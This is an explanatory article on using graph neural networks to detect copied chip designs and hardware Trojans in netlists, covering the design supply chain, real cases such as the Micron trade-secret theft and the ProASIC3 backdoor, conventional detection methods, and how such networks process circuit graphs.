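# Machine-learned detection of copied chip designs and hardware Trojans, and how well it withstands attack

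## How a chip is designed, and where a design can be copied or altered

An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit built in patterned layers on a small piece of silicon. Few companies design and manufacture a chip entirely on their own. A company typically licenses some of the circuit blocks it needs, designs the rest, uses commercial software to turn the whole design into a manufacturing drawing, and sends that drawing to a foundry, a factory run by another company. Hardware IP (intellectual property) is a reusable circuit design that its owner licenses or keeps secret.

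When a company buys and combines designs in this way, a block may be an unauthorised copy of another firm's work (IP piracy) or contain hidden malicious logic (a hardware Trojan). Since about 2021, researchers have trained graph neural networks, models that learn from networks of connected items, to look for both in the description of a circuit. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) surveys the early systems. How much such a model can find depends on which description of the circuit it gets and who has handled the design by then.

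### From a line of code to a finished chip

A full adder illustrates the process well because it is small enough to check by hand. It adds three binary digits: a and b, one from each of two numbers, and c, the carry from the previous column. The sum output is 1 when an odd number of these digits are 1, and the carry output is 1 when at least two are. Thirty-two full adders, each with its carry output connected to the next adder, add two 32-bit numbers.

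Designers usually describe a circuit in code before its gates are chosen. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) follows a design from a written specification to code in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. This register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies how data moves between registers, the small memories that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, and what the circuit does to the data on the way. It does not specify which gates to use. For example, the single line of Verilog `assign {carry, sum} = a + b + c;` describes a full adder, specifying the addition but not the circuitry that performs it.

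Synthesis automatically translates RTL into an optimised netlist, a list of the circuit's logic gates and the wires that join them. The synthesis tool looks for a combination of gates that meets the designer's targets for speed, area and power, drawing on a technology library, a catalogue of the gates available in a given manufacturing process. Several different netlists can implement the same RTL. One netlist for the full adder has five gates, with two XOR gates for the sum, and two AND gates and an OR gate for the carry. Another keeps the two XOR gates but computes the carry as (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c), which brings the total to seven gates. A third consists of nine NAND gates.

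These netlists are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs for every input, whatever gates they use. Engineers can check this for a full adder by trying all eight possible inputs. A 32-bit adder has 2^65 possible inputs, counting the initial carry bit, and testing a billion per second would take more than a thousand years, so engineers prove equivalence mathematically instead. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, lists the methods in use, including logic solvers, which search for an input on which two circuits differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

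A pirated block usually keeps its function but has different gates, because whoever reuses the RTL synthesizes it again with a different library and different targets. A Trojan typically changes the function, often for only a tiny share of inputs, and leaves most of the gates alone.

After synthesis, other software places every gate and routes every wire. This produces the layout, a geometric description of the chip that the foundry needs to make it, in a file format called GDSII. Around this time, design houses also add circuitry that the chip doesn't need for its function, such as scan chains, which let a tester reach the registers inside a finished chip. The foundry then fabricates the chips, an assembly firm packages them, and an equipment maker builds them into a product.

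### Who holds the design at each stage

Even a routine microcontroller passes through several firms before it reaches a finished product, and responsibility for its integrity is divided among them (*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, 2026). The firms differ considerably in what they have access to, and therefore in how they could copy or alter the design.

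| Party | What it holds | What it could copy | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP vendor | Its own block, as RTL, netlist or layout | Another firm's design, which it then sells as its own | The block, before delivery |
| Integrator or external design house | Licensed blocks and the RTL and netlist of the whole chip | Licensed blocks, beyond the terms of the licence | Any part of the design |
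| Tool supplier | Usually no design, though its software reads and rewrites the files | Little, unless the software sends files out | In principle, whatever the software writes |
| Foundry | The layout | The whole chip, or extra units of it | The layout and the masks |
| Tester | Finished chips and test patterns | Part of the design's behaviour | Nothing in the circuit, but it can let a bad chip pass |
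| End user | Finished chips | The netlist, at high cost | Nothing in the circuit |

An IP vendor may deliver a block as RTL (soft IP), a netlist (firm IP) or a layout (hard IP). *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, by Polian, Becker and Regazzoni, treats each form as a place where a Trojan could enter. The integrator connects the purchased code to its own. Some owners then do synthesis and layout in-house, while others send their RTL or netlist to an external design house. Sisejkovic and colleagues note that the design house can be the first outsider with full access to the IP.

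Most design companies have to use an outside foundry. Alrahis and colleagues attribute this to the exorbitant cost of a modern plant, and name Intel and Samsung as exceptions. A foundry that receives only the layout can still extract the netlist from it, according to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025). It can also make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus without the validation the customer would have expected.

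Recovering a design is hardest for the end user, who has to work back from a finished chip to a netlist. A laboratory must remove the package, strip the layers, photograph each one under an electron microscope, stitch thousands of images together and identify the transistors and wires in them. Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of the equipment in the millions of dollars. Reverse engineering by an end user is still a recognised threat. *CRESS* (2026), which proposes a scoring system for such attacks, gives the example of an end user who recovers a proprietary multiplier circuit to reuse it. It rates the impact on the design's confidentiality as high and assigns no other impact.

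Deciding which party to suspect most is a matter of judgement, since Sisejkovic and colleagues (2023) knew of no Trojan reported in the wild. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) hold that a Trojan can enter a chip only during design, integration or manufacturing. They give a conspiracy of all the parties at those stages a severity of 10. The severity falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so they regard the designer as the greater danger. A designer knows the circuit well enough to trigger the Trojan with a condition that almost never occurs, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to detect. The scores rank the threats but do not measure how much worse one is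 than another.

Polian and colleagues also play down the threat from foundries, on economic grounds. There are few foundries, they cannot move their plants quickly, and a customer who discovered a Trojan would know whom to sue. Much the same applies to the large tool vendors. The argument is weaker for a small IP vendor with little reputation to lose, so an integrator has good reason to examine most closely the blocks it buys.

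The ranking is different for theft. Rekhi and colleagues consider a design protected by logic locking, in which added gates prevent the circuit from working correctly without a secret key. The foundry is a strong adversary by itself because it has seen designs from many customers and can look for familiar structures in the locked one. The user has a working chip, the tester has some inputs with their correct outputs, and the integrator may know how the design divides into blocks. Because each has something the others lack, the white paper treats collusion among them as the worst case.

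### When copying is piracy

Alrahis and colleagues describe IP piracy as stealing a design to build competing devices without paying for research and development. More broadly, the term covers any unauthorised copying, reuse or resale of a hardware design, so an integrator that licenses a block for one product but uses it in three also commits piracy. Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, in *Hardware Security*, group piracy with overbuilding (the foundry's surplus production) and list reverse engineering and counterfeiting separately. This division is sensible because reverse engineering is a method, and often a legal one.

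It is lawful to reuse a design under a licence, or an open-source design on its published terms. Independent design generally does not violate trade secret law either. In the United States Code, *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines misappropriation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy, or disclosing or using it without consent while knowing it was obtained that way. The definition of improper means expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation.

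American law also has a separate chapter for chip layouts, which it calls mask works. The chapter, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, gives the owner of a layout the exclusive right to reproduce it for ten years but no rights in the idea behind it. A competitor may reproduce the layout to analyse it, and may use what it learns in an original layout of its own. The chapter does not protect designs that are "staple, commonplace, or familiar in the semiconductor industry" unless their combination is original. A full adder is almost certainly such a design.

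*Should patent infringement require proof of copying?* describes patent infringement as a strict liability offence, meaning that the patent owner need not prove copying. Vermont, in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, wants the law to change but accepts that independent invention is no defence. A firm can therefore infringe a patent with a circuit it designed independently. It can also pirate a design that no patent covers.

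Comparing circuits can therefore reveal probable reuse, but not whether a licence covered it. A full adder is a standard textbook circuit, so finding one in both netlists is little evidence of copying. If the netlists share ten thousand gates in an unusual arrangement, they probably have a common origin. An assessor who finds such a match has reason to ask for the licensing paperwork, but does not yet have enough evidence to show that the reuse was unauthorised.

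### What makes a circuit a Trojan

A hardware Trojan is malicious logic added to a circuit. It usually has two parts, a trigger that detects a rare condition and a payload that then carries out the attack. Until the condition occurs, the infected design behaves like a clean one. A Trojan would be hard to hide in a full adder on its own, since anyone can try all eight inputs. Inside a processor, however, a tampered adder could work correctly for years and then produce a wrong carry after a particular sequence of events elsewhere on the chip.

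Researchers usually classify Trojans by the six attributes in Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*. Trust-Hub is the public collection of Trojan-infected circuits on which they train and test most detectors.

| Attribute | Kinds |
|---|---|
| Insertion phase | Specification, design, fabrication, testing, assembly and packaging |
| Abstraction level | System, development environment, RTL, gate, layout, physical |
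| Activation | Always on; or triggered by elapsed time, a physical condition, user input or another component's output |
| Effect | Changes the function, degrades performance, leaks information, denies service |
| Location | Processor, memory, input/output, power supply, clock grid |
| Physical characteristics | Functional or parametric type; size; distribution; whether the layout changes |

Trust-Hub lists testing as a phase in which Trojans are inserted, while Rekhi and colleagues exclude it. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because Trust-Hub describes a dishonest tester as concealing an existing Trojan, not adding one. The difference between functional and parametric Trojans matters more for detection. Functional Trojans add or remove transistors or gates, while parametric Trojans alter a property of the existing circuitry, such as the thickness of a wire. Some Trojans have no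 trigger and start working when the chip powers up, so a detector that looks only for rarely active signals may miss them.

A hardware Trojan differs from a bug in that it is inserted deliberately. In a NIST report, Mell and Bojanova (2024) describe 98 scenarios in which hardware weaknesses lead to a security failure, and trace the problem to bugs in circuit designs and firmware, which can arise without malice. Gebali (2024) likewise distinguishes Trojans from manufacturing faults, which result accidentally from an imperfect process.

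A deliberate vendor backdoor is harder to classify, because the party entitled to design the chip builds in the hidden access for itself, perhaps for maintenance or testing. The access is therefore part of the design its owner intended, whereas a Trojan goes against the intentions of the people who own or commission the design. This distinction is less clear for purchased IP. Tehranipoor (2021), in *Hardware Trojan*, lists both Trojans and hidden backdoors among the threats from an IP vendor, and an integrator who finds unexplained logic in a block may not care much which it is. Polian and colleagues mention one supposed manipulation that turned out to be an undocumented test-access feature. The same gates could be a mistake, a convenience or an attack, and a detector that examines gates can at most flag them as suspicious.

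### Why the netlist is a useful place to check

By the time a netlist of the whole chip exists, the integrator has joined the logic blocks, and design tools have synthesized the soft IP and made their own changes. A check of the RTL alone would miss anything added during synthesis, and it could not cover blocks supplied as firm IP, which come without source code. At the netlist stage, nobody has yet paid for masks, so a company that finds a problem can correct a file or reject a supplier. After fabrication, it might have to scrap the chips. The best netlist to check is the last one before the design goes to the foundry, because test and clock circuitry can be added after synthesis.

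Netlists can also be used to compare products. A design owner who suspects a rival of piracy can seldom see the rival's RTL, but can in principle have a netlist recovered from the rival's chip.

What an assessor can conclude from a netlist depends on whether they have a golden reference, a trusted copy of the design or chip to compare it with. Given a trusted five-gate full adder, a solver can prove that the nine-gate version matches it or find an input for which their outputs differ. A design's owner has such a copy when a netlist comes back from an external design house. A buyer of third-party IP usually does not, because its only copy came from the vendor it is trying to check. Comparing the vendor's RTL with the netlist synthesized from it does not reveal a Trojan that was already in the RTL, because both contain it. Polian and colleagues expect a Trojan in the specification to be almost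 impossible to detect, because there is no trusted reference at all. Learned Trojan detectors are of most interest to buyers who have no golden reference.

Working at this level is harder because synthesis discards most of what makes code readable. One line of arithmetic becomes a handful of unlabelled gates, which may be merged with those of a neighbouring block. Much of the research that Karadağ and colleagues review is aimed at recovering the lost structure by grouping gates into registers, adders and larger modules.

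Some changes also do not appear in the integrator's netlist. If a foundry alters the layout or the masks, the netlist on file does not change. A parametric Trojan, such as a thinned wire, does not alter the list of gates and connections. Malicious firmware is also outside the netlist, and *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* describes programming, repair and refurbishment as the most plausible points for it to enter. To look for added or missing gates after fabrication, the assessor has to recover a second netlist from a finished chip. This recovery introduces errors, but nearly all the analysis algorithms that Karadağ and colleagues examined assume an error-free netlist. It also generally destroys the chip, so even a perfect result describes a chip that can no longer be used.

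## What real cases show, and what conventional checks leave undetected

Papers on learned detectors tend to justify the work with the same few incidents. *AttackGNN* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2024) cites the theft of trade secrets from the memory maker Micron as an example of IP piracy, and a "backdoor" in a military-grade chip as an example of a hardware Trojan. Both incidents happened, but the Micron charges did not concern a netlist, and nobody has shown that the backdoor was malicious.

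### The theft of Micron's trade secrets

In September 2018 a US grand jury indicted the Taiwanese foundry United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Chinese state-owned company called Fujian Jinhua that was set up to make memory chips, and three men who had worked for Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary before joining UMC. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018), one of the men took more than 900 files with him, and UMC used Micron's secrets to develop memory technology for Jinhua.

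In the indictment, prosecutors valued Micron's secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion to UMC and Jinhua, including the research costs that the two companies avoided. Gohil and colleagues put Micron's loss at an estimated $8.75 billion, but that figure is the prosecutors' upper estimate of what the accused stood to gain, which is weak evidence of what Micron lost.

UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine (U.S. Department of Justice, *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*). It admitted that an employee had used a file of Micron's secrets to adjust UMC's design rules. UMC later settled with Micron for an undisclosed sum (Tom's Hardware, *UMC Settles Technology Theft Legal Battle With Micron*). Jinhua went to trial without a jury, and the judge found it not guilty because prosecutors had failed to prove that it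 misappropriated Micron's data (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets*).

None of the eight trade secrets in the indictment is a netlist. Four are long documents that describe the manufacturing process step by step, two are tables of settings for implanting atoms in the silicon, and one is a set of design rules, which specify details such as the distance between neighbouring elements. The eighth is the process as a whole. A rival could use all of this to make a memory chip with an entirely original circuit, and comparing its netlist with Micron's would reveal no copying. Investigators didn't need such a comparison, because UMC's own IT department found Micron's material on an employee's computer, and Taiwanese authorities later searched the company's offices.

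The case is good evidence that companies steal valuable chip technology, but weak evidence of how often they copy circuits, which is harder to document. Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026) describes patent infringement in semiconductors as difficult to prove, especially for smaller companies, and offers high-resolution analysis of chip layouts as evidence. Von Rekowski (2026) reports in *Patentstreit* that the Munich researchers behind this service expose a chip layer by layer to reconstruct its circuits. The existence of such a service suggests that some owners suspect copying, but doesn't show how many of them are right.

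### The backdoor in a military-grade chip

The best-known Trojan case began in May 2012, when a draft of *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, by Skorobogatov and Woods, leaked onto the internet. They had studied the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. They found undocumented functions, unlocked by a secret key, in the chip's JTAG circuitry, a standard interface for testing. They recovered the key through a side channel, a physical signal, such as power consumption, that varies with what the chip is computing. Anyone with the key and physical access to the chip could reprogram it or read out the customer's design, and no software update could prevent this.

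News reports soon claimed that Chinese manufacturers were planting backdoors in American weapons. On his page *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever saying this. But his own publicity gave a similar impression, since a letter on the same page describes an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer".

Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* reported that the maker, Microsemi, could at first neither confirm nor deny the finding. Microsemi then said that it disabled the internal test facility in every device it shipped, and that only a customer's passcode could reopen it. The researchers replied that this protection depended on a special fuse that Microsemi had not told customers to program, and that one key opened the chips in four product families. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon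 Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces both statements and one researcher's view that the functions were probably a debugging feature. Robert Graham of Errata Security (2012) suspected that both sides were right. He thought that the chip had several security levels, and that customers were shipping products at a lower level without realising that a higher one existed.

According to Skorobogatov's page, Microsemi has since confirmed that the backdoor is the factory test interface. That makes it a vendor backdoor, not a Trojan, and a check against the maker's own golden reference would not have flagged it.

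### How many malicious insertions anyone has confirmed

The public record contains no clear case of an outsider inserting a malicious circuit into someone else's chip. Takshashila Institution's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) notes "a striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances". John Hallman, who manages trust and security products at the design-tool company Siemens EDA, said much the same in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, but warned that hardware companies are far more secretive than software companies. The most famous allegation since 2012 is Bloomberg's 2018 report that someone had added a tiny chip to Supermicro's server boards. New Electronics' *Trust no-one* reports that government agencies on both sides of the Atlantic could find no evidence for it. An extra chip on a board would also not be in any netlist.

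A stronger case is an access-card chip from the Chinese maker Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, in which the security company Quarkslab found a hardware backdoor. Anyone who knows the backdoor's key can break the user's own keys after a few minutes with the card. The backdoor certainly exists, though its purpose is unknown. It is in the maker's own product, so it resembles the 2012 case more than an insertion by a third party.

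The Takshashila Institution attributes the lack of cases to the difficulty of finding a well-designed backdoor. That may be right, but it doesn't establish how many Trojans exist, or whether any do.

Laboratory work provides solid evidence that a capable attacker could carry out such attacks, but doesn't show how many have done so. Researchers at TalTech, a university in Tallinn, had a chip manufactured with four Trojans in the layout of an encryption circuit, and confirmed with ordinary laboratory equipment that all four leaked information. The project took more than a year. Semiconductor Engineering also describes A2, a University of Michigan attack from 2016 that needs as little as one gate.

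### Testing for a trigger that almost never occurs

The simplest check on a chip is to apply inputs and see whether the outputs are right. This requires a working chip or a simulation, and a specification of the correct outputs. It can miss a Trojan that activates only under rare conditions, because the test inputs may never trigger it.

Suppose a Trojan activates only when 64 independent signals, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, take one exact combination of values. There are 2^64 possible combinations, about 1.84 × 10^19, so random tests will need that many attempts on average to hit the right one. At a billion tests a second, this takes about 585 years, and a year of testing would have roughly a 1 in 585 chance of success. A thousand testers working in parallel would cut the average to seven months, but ten more signals in the trigger would raise it back to about 600 years, since 2^10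 is 1,024.

The calculation somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. Signals inside a real circuit are seldom independent, and test engineers can target conditions that ordinary operation rarely produces instead of choosing inputs at random. *COVERT* (2026) does this statistically for off-the-shelf hardware, trying to activate Trojans through events inside the processor. Still, directed tests work best when the engineer has guessed roughly what kind of trigger to look for.

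Some Trojans would pass a functional test even if it activated them. A circuit that leaks a key through its power consumption, as one of TalTech's did, can still encrypt every message correctly. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends routine functional and electrical testing as a complement to physical inspection, because it is cheap and leaves the chip intact.

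### Comparing power, timing and emissions

A Trojan's extra gates draw current and can slow the signals they touch, even while its payload is dormant. Engineers use side-channel comparison to look for these effects without needing the trigger to fire. They measure a suspect chip's power, delay or electromagnetic emissions and compare them with those of a trusted chip or with a statistical model of what the design should produce.

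Small variations in manufacturing make every chip differ slightly in power use and speed, and these differences may hide the effect of a Trojan of a few dozen gates in a design of a million. A trusted chip for comparison can also be hard to find, since a Trojan in a purchased block ends up in every chip made from the design.

### Photographing the finished chip

Imaging gives the most direct evidence of what a foundry made and has the best published detection results of the physical checks. In 2023 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy photographed the lowest layers of four chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a predesigned gate or other small circuit from the technology library. The team could not alter finished chips, so a colleague altered the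 design files and the others searched for the discrepancies without knowing where they were.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* reports finding 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. That rate is low per cell, but more than nine in ten flagged cells were false alarms, and somebody would have to check each one. All three misses were on the smallest chip, made at 28 nanometres (nm).

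The team hoped that better images would solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to test this. They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged many examples to remove noise. They then scored how closely the dots matched in pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, where 1 is a perfect match.

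| Chip | Changes missed in 2023 | Average similarity of cell pairs | Pairs with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0 | 0.373 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |

The new method caught every change in the 2023 test, but it raised many more false alarms on the 65 nm chip. The test did not include the changes that are hardest to detect. Most of the pairs that look nearly identical are a gate and its inverse, such as XOR and XNOR, which give opposite outputs for the same inputs. In the five-gate full adder, replacing the final XOR with an XNOR would make every sum digit wrong, and a test of the eight possible input combinations would expose it immediately. In a part of a processor that tests seldom exercise, the same swap could escape both testing and microscope inspection. Dorschel and colleagues designed two processors in which two or three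 such swaps disabled the check on a program's privileges. They demonstrated this using images of real cells but did not manufacture either processor.

A designer can counter at least this particular attack by avoiding the ambiguous cells, so that a substituted one has no legitimate lookalikes. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power by only 0.022%.

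Cost is the larger obstacle. The equipment runs to millions of dollars, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. The paper concludes that the method suits only a small number of chips. The usual preparation also destroys the chip. If a foundry altered one chip in a hundred, a laboratory that opened ten would have about a 10% chance of opening an altered one.

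Imaging also needs a trusted layout, so it does not help an integrator worried about a purchased block. Dorschel and colleagues assume the design was clean when it left the design house and explicitly exclude malicious third-party IP.

### Analysing the design file

Checks on the netlist avoid the expense of opening chips, and some of them need no reference. One family uses two measures from test engineering. Controllability is how hard it is to set a signal to a given value from the circuit's inputs, and observability is how hard it is to see that value at the outputs. In SCOAP, the common scoring scheme, setting a circuit input to 1 scores 1, and getting a 1 out of an AND gate scores the sum of its inputs' scores plus 1. A two-input AND gate fed directly by circuit inputs therefore scores 3. A tree of 63 such gates, which produces a 1 only when all 64 of its inputs are 1, scores 127. Computing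 these scores takes a few seconds and makes the trigger stand out, whereas random inputs would take 585 years to hit it.

Salmani's COTD, which *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans* (2020) cites, uses controllability and observability to separate suspicious signals from ordinary ones in a netlist, without a golden reference. It assumes that malicious logic is hard to control or observe and that legitimate logic mostly isn't. But legitimate error handlers and debugging circuits can also be hard to control or observe, and an attacker who knows the measures can try to design a Trojan that isn't. An always-on Trojan also has no rare trigger to find.

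Formal verification uses proof instead of trial and error. Given a golden reference, a solver may find a 64-bit trigger without trying every possible value. Without a reference, engineers have to write down properties the circuit must satisfy, for example that a secret key never reaches a debugging port. A proof covers only the stated property, so a Trojan that leaks the key through power consumption would not violate it. For large designs, engineers often prove a property only for a certain number of clock ticks, so the proof does not cover a Trojan that counts for longer before acting.

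For piracy, the corresponding check is graph matching. An analyst who has both the owner's netlist and the suspect's treats each as a graph, with gates as points and wires as links, and searches for one design inside the other. This works well on a verbatim copy but fails when synthesis has changed the gates. The five-gate full adder and the nine-NAND version do the same thing but have no type of gate in common, so an exact search for one will never find the other. Looser matching tolerates some differences but produces more accidental matches. The search can also become very slow, because no known algorithm finds one graph inside another quickly in every case.

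### Protections that the owner must build in

Some methods, such as watermarking, work only if the owner prepares the design before releasing it. A watermark is a hidden feature that identifies the owner, such as an unusual but harmless choice of structure. Finding one in a rival's chip is better evidence of copying than general resemblance, but resynthesizing the circuit may erase a watermark that depends on particular gates.

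Logic locking is meant to prevent copying rather than prove it. In the full adder, a designer could add an XOR gate to the sum output and connect its other input to a key bit. If the correct bit is 0, a thief who supplies 1 gets the wrong sum every time. Real designs use many key bits, and the owner loads the key after manufacture so that the foundry never has it. The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret, and machine learning has made the key easier to guess. Gohil and colleagues describe OMLA, a graph neural network that predicts key bits from the gates around them with a reported accuracy of 89.55%. On a 64-bit key, that would be about 57 correct bits. Locking also does not remove Trojans that were already in the design.

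Designers can add circuits that check for Trojans while the chip is running. But *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans* points out that anyone who tampers with the chip during manufacture can also alter any added detection circuitry.

### The case for learned detectors

An integrator with a purchased netlist and no golden reference has few good options among these checks. It can run tests, compute testability measures and prove the properties it thinks of. A learned detector is meant to use the whole structure of the circuit, including patterns nobody has written down as rules. The argument for using one has four parts, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

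A Trojan detector can run without a golden reference. GNN4TJ, one of the detectors that Gohil and colleagues describe, takes a single circuit and classifies it as clean or infected. Its training circuits must already be labelled, so the buyer has to trust the training data instead of a reference copy of the design. GNN4IP, which detects copied designs, scores the similarity of two circuits, so the owner still has to supply the original.

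Learned detectors analyse a file, so they need no added circuitry or chip area and can examine old designs that carry no watermark or lock.

The speed of machine-learned detection on large chips is partly unproven. A trained graph neural network combines each gate's features with those of its neighbours a fixed number of times, so the work should grow roughly in proportion to the number of gates and wires, an advantage over searching through all possible matches. But this estimate leaves out the time needed to train the model and review its false alarms, and it gives little indication of memory use on very large designs. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that industrial chips often have hundreds of thousands to millions of nets (a net is a wire together with everything it connects). Public benchmarks are much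 smaller, so a short running time on one of them does not show how long an integrator's job would take.

The remaining claim, that a model will recognise Trojans unlike those in its training set, matters most and has the least support. Developers have measured high detection rates, often above 95%, but on Trojans that researchers made, because there are no confirmed malicious insertions to train on. Nobody knows how closely a real attacker's work would resemble these academic examples. Popryho and colleagues tested representative graph-learning models on new Trojan-like circuits, which they had generated automatically in industrial-scale netlists, and the models failed to detect them.

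## How a graph neural network reads a netlist

Before a graph neural network (GNN) can process a circuit, software must convert the circuit file into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and describe each node with a list of numbers. The GNN combines those numbers into a prediction, so it cannot use any information about the circuit that the graph leaves out.

### From netlist to graph

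The usual graph of a netlist has one node for each gate and one directed edge for each wire, from the gate that drives it to the gate that receives it. In the five-gate full adder, for example, three gates produce the carry. One AND gate takes a and b, a second takes c and the output of an XOR gate, and an OR gate combines the outputs of the two AND gates. Their graph has three nodes, with an edge from each AND gate to the OR gate.

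In larger circuits, a single wire may connect one gate to a hundred others. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (Kim, 2026) compares several ways to represent such a wire. Linking every pair of its 101 connection points takes 5,050 edges and gives the wire far too much weight, whereas adding a node for the wire itself takes only 101 edges. Full designs also contain loops, because registers feed their outputs back into the logic that sets their next value. Methods that need a loop-free graph have to cut the circuit at the registers.

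Many security models drop edge direction so that information can travel both ways along a wire. Alrahis and colleagues point out that this loses the difference between a gate's inputs and outputs. GNN-RE is a model that identifies adders, multipliers and other sub-circuits in a netlist. It partly makes up for this loss by including each gate's fan-in (how many inputs it has) and fan-out (how many connections its output makes) among its features.

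Each node starts with a set of numbers, called features, that describe it. The most common feature is gate type, written as a list with a 1 in the position for the gate's own type and a 0 for every other type. GNN-RE also records the types of nearby gates and whether the gate connects to the circuit's external ports. *DeepCell* (2025) uses the gate's truth table instead. For an XOR gate this is 0110, repeated to fill 64 positions.

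### From RTL to a data-flow graph

If the RTL source code is available, the graph can be built from it. *HW2VEC* (Yu, Yasaei and colleagues, 2021) presents an open-source tool that merges the design's files, finds the top-level module and parses the code into a syntax tree, which shows how each statement is built. The tool then traces what each signal depends on and joins the results into a data-flow graph. The nodes are signals, constants and operations such as addition or branching, and the edges are dependencies. The full adder's one line of Verilog becomes roughly three inputs, two additions and two outputs, with no gates. Since a netlist is often a Verilog file too, the tool can process it in the same way.

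Yu and colleagues trained Trojan detectors on both kinds of graph and tested them on circuits left out of training. The detector found 98.6% of infected designs with data-flow graphs and 80% with syntax trees. Of the designs it flagged, slightly more were actually infected with syntax trees (90.3%) than with data-flow graphs (87.3%). Data-flow graphs also take much longer to build. They took about eight minutes on average for the two most complex encryption circuits, while syntax trees took about two seconds on average across the whole collection.

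### Message passing

The model's description of a gate is its embedding, a list of numbers that starts out as the gate's features. In each round of message passing, the model updates every embedding using those of the neighbouring gates. Alrahis, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks*, write one round as:

Z(l) = Aggregate(A, Z(l−1); θ(l−1))

Here Z(l) is a table of embeddings after round l, with one row per gate, and Z(0) holds the original features. A is the adjacency matrix, a grid of 0s and 1s that shows which gates are connected. θ(l−1) is the set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In each round, the model combines the previous round's embeddings of connected gates and transforms the result using the weights.

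The combining step is usually a sum, an average or a maximum, none of which depends on the order of the neighbours. This suits an AND gate, whose inputs are interchangeable, but it suits a multiplexer less well. One of a multiplexer's inputs selects which of the others to pass on, and a plain average does not record which wire feeds which input.

After the last round, a readout pools all the gate embeddings into one embedding for the whole circuit, again by summing, averaging or taking the maximum. A classifier, often a small neural network, turns that embedding into a score for each possible label. During training, the software compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

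Each round adds information to a gate's embedding from gates one connection farther away. In the previous section's example, a tree of 63 AND gates detects one combination of 64 signals. After two rounds, the final gate's embedding reflects only seven of the tree's gates: the final gate, the two that feed it and the four that feed those. Covering the whole tree would take five rounds. The Trojan detector GNN4TJ and the piracy detector GNN4IP both use two rounds, but on data-flow graphs, where one node can represent many gates.

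With more rounds, repeated averaging can make all the embeddings look alike, and a short embedding can hold only limited information about a large neighbourhood. Kim finds that circuit models commonly use between two and eight rounds. Some models instead process the gates in the order that signals flow, so one pass can carry information to a gate from everything upstream, though that information still has to fit into an embedding of fixed length.

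### One round on three gates

A simplified model of the three carry gates is enough to show the arithmetic. It ignores the direction of the wires and has no trained weights. Each embedding has four positions, for AND, OR, NAND and inverter, and a gate's new embedding is the average of its own and its neighbours' embeddings. Each AND gate has one neighbour, the OR gate, and the OR gate has both AND gates as neighbours.

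| Gate | Start | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| First AND | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| Second AND | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| OR | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0) |

The OR gate's new first number is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67, because both its neighbours are AND gates. Averaging the three rows gives the circuit's embedding, (0.56, 0.44, 0, 0).

### A verdict on the circuit or on each gate

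In graph-level detection, the classifier receives only the circuit embedding and assigns one label to the whole design. Node-level detection skips the readout and classifies each gate from its own embedding. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) uses both approaches for a different purpose, classifying whole netlists by function in one task and assigning each gate to a sub-circuit in the other.

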